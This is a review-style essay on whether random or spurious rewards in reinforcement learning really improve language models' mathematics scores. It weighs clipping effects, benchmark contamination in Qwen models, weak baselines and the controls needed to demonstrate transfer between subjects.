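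The rewards brought out at least one useful habit, writing Python code. Before training, the model did this in 65 per cent of its answers, even though it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the others. After training with random rewards, 95.6 per cent of answers contained code. Using code in every answer, with unchanged accuracy, would have raised the original score by 11.5 points, about half of the actual gain. This estimate assumes that code works equally well on the problems where the model had avoided it.

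Shao and colleagues also tested the habit directly by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised the untrained model's score by 15.0 points. In a blog post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they describe an irrelevant prompt that raised it by 19.4 points. Neither method changed the model's weights, so much of the ability must already have been there.

The effect was much weaker outside this family. Random rewards helped the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B more slowly, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly only with the other rewards. The scores of two versions of OLMo2-7B stayed roughly flat with spurious rewards and rose significantly only with correct ones. Four Llama models gained little or got worse. Asking OLMo2 or the Llama models to use Python also lowered their scores. Presumably, a random reward can strengthen a useful behavior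 only if the model already has it.

### How a random reward can teach anything

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, which limits how far an update can move the probability of each token. One would otherwise expect random rewards to cancel out, because GRPO's adjustments for a group of answers average zero. With the usual limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.5 should stay between 0.4 and 0.6. Once it leaves this range, GRPO applies only adjustments that pull it back. The corrections at the two edges roughly cancel.

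Wu and colleagues work through the case of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has any effect and the token's probability rises on average. Random rewards would then strengthen whatever the model is already confident about, whether that is a good habit or a memorised answer.

Shao and colleagues tested this by removing the clipping. Code use and accuracy no longer rose reliably, although some runs improved or got worse by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, derived a limit on the size of the clipping effect and concluded that it is too small to teach the model anything useful by itself. In their account, clipping makes the model's answers less varied, and random rewards help only if the model is already strong, because a strong model gives few wrong answers that could be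 rewarded by chance.

### Test problems the models had seen

Wu and colleagues suspected that the Qwen models had memorized the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and had it continue the text. It reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6 per cent. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released in May 2025, after the Qwen model, neither model completed any of the problems word for word.

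Qwen3-4B-Base, the model in the four-subject experiment, reproduced 21.8 per cent of the MATH-500 problems, so at least a fifth of the mathematics test was probably in its pretraining data. Training on science, logic or puzzles could have helped it retrieve those answers without any transfer of reasoning.

Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance. Random rewards gave unstable results and at most marginal gains, which were even smaller on the longer problems. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

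They also found that the untrained model scored 72.2 per cent on MATH-500 without the chat template. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, random rewards had raised the score from 49.4 to 70.8 per cent, slightly below that baseline, and correct rewards had raised it to 78.5. Measured from 72.2, the gain from correct rewards shrinks from about 29 points to about 6. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found similarly weak baselines in most of the seven popular reinforcement learning papers they reviewed, including Shao and colleagues'. They argue that better prompts and better ways of reading off the answer could produce much of the gain without any training.

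### Replies in 2026

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorised answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. As training with wrong rewards went on, the model assigned higher probability to the MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the full text of the problems. In Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell. Copying internal signals from the trained model into the version from before this training suggested that the model retrieves answers in layers 18 to 20. Strengthening or weakening certain units there raised or lowered its scores on contaminated tests.

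This is good evidence of retrieval, but Yan and colleagues assumed that a question was leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. The model may have got some of those questions right because training improved the format of its answers. On LiveMathBench, they found small gains on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, and they think format may be the reason.

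Contamination doesn't explain all the gains. Chen and colleagues report that random rewards improved Llama models as well as Qwen-Math and QwQ. The Llama result matters more because QwQ and Qwen come from the same developer. But the researchers tested mainly on MATH-500, and they cite another study in which random rewards didn't help consistently and sometimes did harm.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided leaked problems by generating new arithmetic word problems. They took copies of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its development, and trained each with correct or random rewards. Mid-training is a stage after pretraining that uses a smaller, selected set of data. These are the average gains, in points:

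| Copy of the model | Starting score | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | – | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| End of pretraining | 2.5 | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| Early in mid-training | 13.5 | – | +26.8 |

Random rewards can therefore help on problems the model has never seen, once it has had enough of the right earlier training. But the effect is erratic. Four of the eight runs early in mid-training produced most of the 26.8-point average gain. Across twelve mid-training copies, the average gain ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three copies averaged gains above 10 points.

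To test whether the state of the model mattered, Mao and colleagues took one copy from mid-training and one from the end of pretraining, and trained both on identical saved answers with identical random rewards. The mid-training copy gained 4.5 or 13.7 points on average, depending on which copy had written the answers, while the pretraining copy gained 0.6 or 2.9. Since the training signal was the same, the difference must come from what each copy had already learned.

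Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. When the whole prompt was random, no run got above 23 per cent. Reporting the best of 32 runs exaggerates the typical effect, and picking that run requires the correct answers, which training with a random reward is supposed to do without. Still, it is striking that a model could improve at mathematics by training on requests to solve a problem, without being given any problems.

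These results are compatible with Wu and colleagues' if random rewards help only with tasks a model can almost do already. The 10-step expressions that Wu and colleagues used were probably too hard for their model to benefit. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, leaves open whether clipping, contamination or model strength explains the gains, because the studies used different prompts, settings and models. The three could also work together, since clipping could strengthen memorised answers in one model and a sound method in another.

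### Studies that found broad transfer

*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports much larger gains from mathematics training than the 3.8 points in the four-subject matrix. Training on either of two mathematics datasets raised the average puzzle score from 9.1 per cent, to 24.1 per cent with one and 21.1 per cent with the other, with identical settings in every run. Coding scores fell after the same training, so the model didn't simply get better at everything. The gains may reflect a skill that mathematics and the puzzles share, but a model with more unused ability at these puzzles would also have improved.

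*REASONING GYM* (2025) introduces a large collection of generated problems. Training on algorithmic tasks improved algebra by 29.1 per cent and geometry by 22.3 per cent. The researchers kept the test subjects out of training and ran each experiment three times, so leaked problems or a lucky run are less likely to explain the gains. Training on games improved algebra by 21.8 per cent, even though the models did poorly on the games themselves. The researchers think the games taught the models to satisfy constraints, but it seems more likely that the training brought out algebra the models already knew, since they can hardly have transferred a skill they hadn't learned.

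Of these studies, *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) is the most careful about chance and format. The researchers trained models to find counterexamples, which a program checked, and used no problems from the test sets. Over four random seeds, the MATH-500 score rose from 13 to 55 per cent after the models imitated worked examples, then to 65 per cent after reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute much of the first gain to format, because the untrained model rarely put its answer where the grader looked. They count the 10 points gained during reinforcement learning as real transfer.

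The seeds agree closely, so the 10-point gain is not luck. But Wu and colleagues measured 68.0 per cent for Qwen3-4B-Base and 64.2 for the chat version, both without extra training and each in its better format. The final 65 is therefore no higher than a model of this kind can already score. Also, even if the new training data contains no test problems, the pretraining data may.

### Controls for a claim of transfer between subjects

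To show that logic training teaches reasoning useful in mathematics, researchers need a control run with the same logic problems and random rewards. Only the difference in mathematics scores between the two runs can come from learning to solve the problems correctly. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such baselines. Results with random rewards vary so much that the comparison should average over many seeds. A fair test of the untrained model also requires the prompt format that suits it best.

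A second comparison should train a model on an unrelated subject with meaningful rewards, such as chat prompts scored by another model. If logic training adds 24 points in mathematics and chat training adds 22, at most about 2 points can be specific to logic. A comparison with random rewards can't show this on its own, because meaningful rewards in any subject may teach a model to finish its answers and check its work.

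The test problems should date from after the model's training data ends. The 2025 AIME met this condition for all the models Shao and colleagues tested. On that exam, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score changed by −0.4 to +4.5 points after training with the rewards that didn't use correct answers, whereas random rewards raised its score on the 2024 AIME by about 10 points. These figures are rough, because a single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. Newly generated problems allow a much larger test, though they tend to be simpler.

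Finally, the experiment needs a base model that lacks the target skill, and a low score isn't enough to show this. Mao and colleagues found two copies of OLMo-2-7B that both scored 3.5 per cent in arithmetic, but the best run with correct rewards raised the copy from early in pretraining to only 8.5 per cent and the other to 55 per cent. A model with random starting weights certainly lacks the skill, but like the early copy, it may be unable to learn much from reinforcement learning.

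The copy from the end of pretraining is more useful for testing transfer because it can learn arithmetic but doesn't improve much from just any training. Correct rewards in arithmetic raised its score by 79.5 points, while random ones raised it by only 4.3. If training it on knights and knaves raised its arithmetic score by 30 or 40 points, that would be much better evidence of transfer than the 24 points that Qwen3-4B-Base gained on MATH-500.
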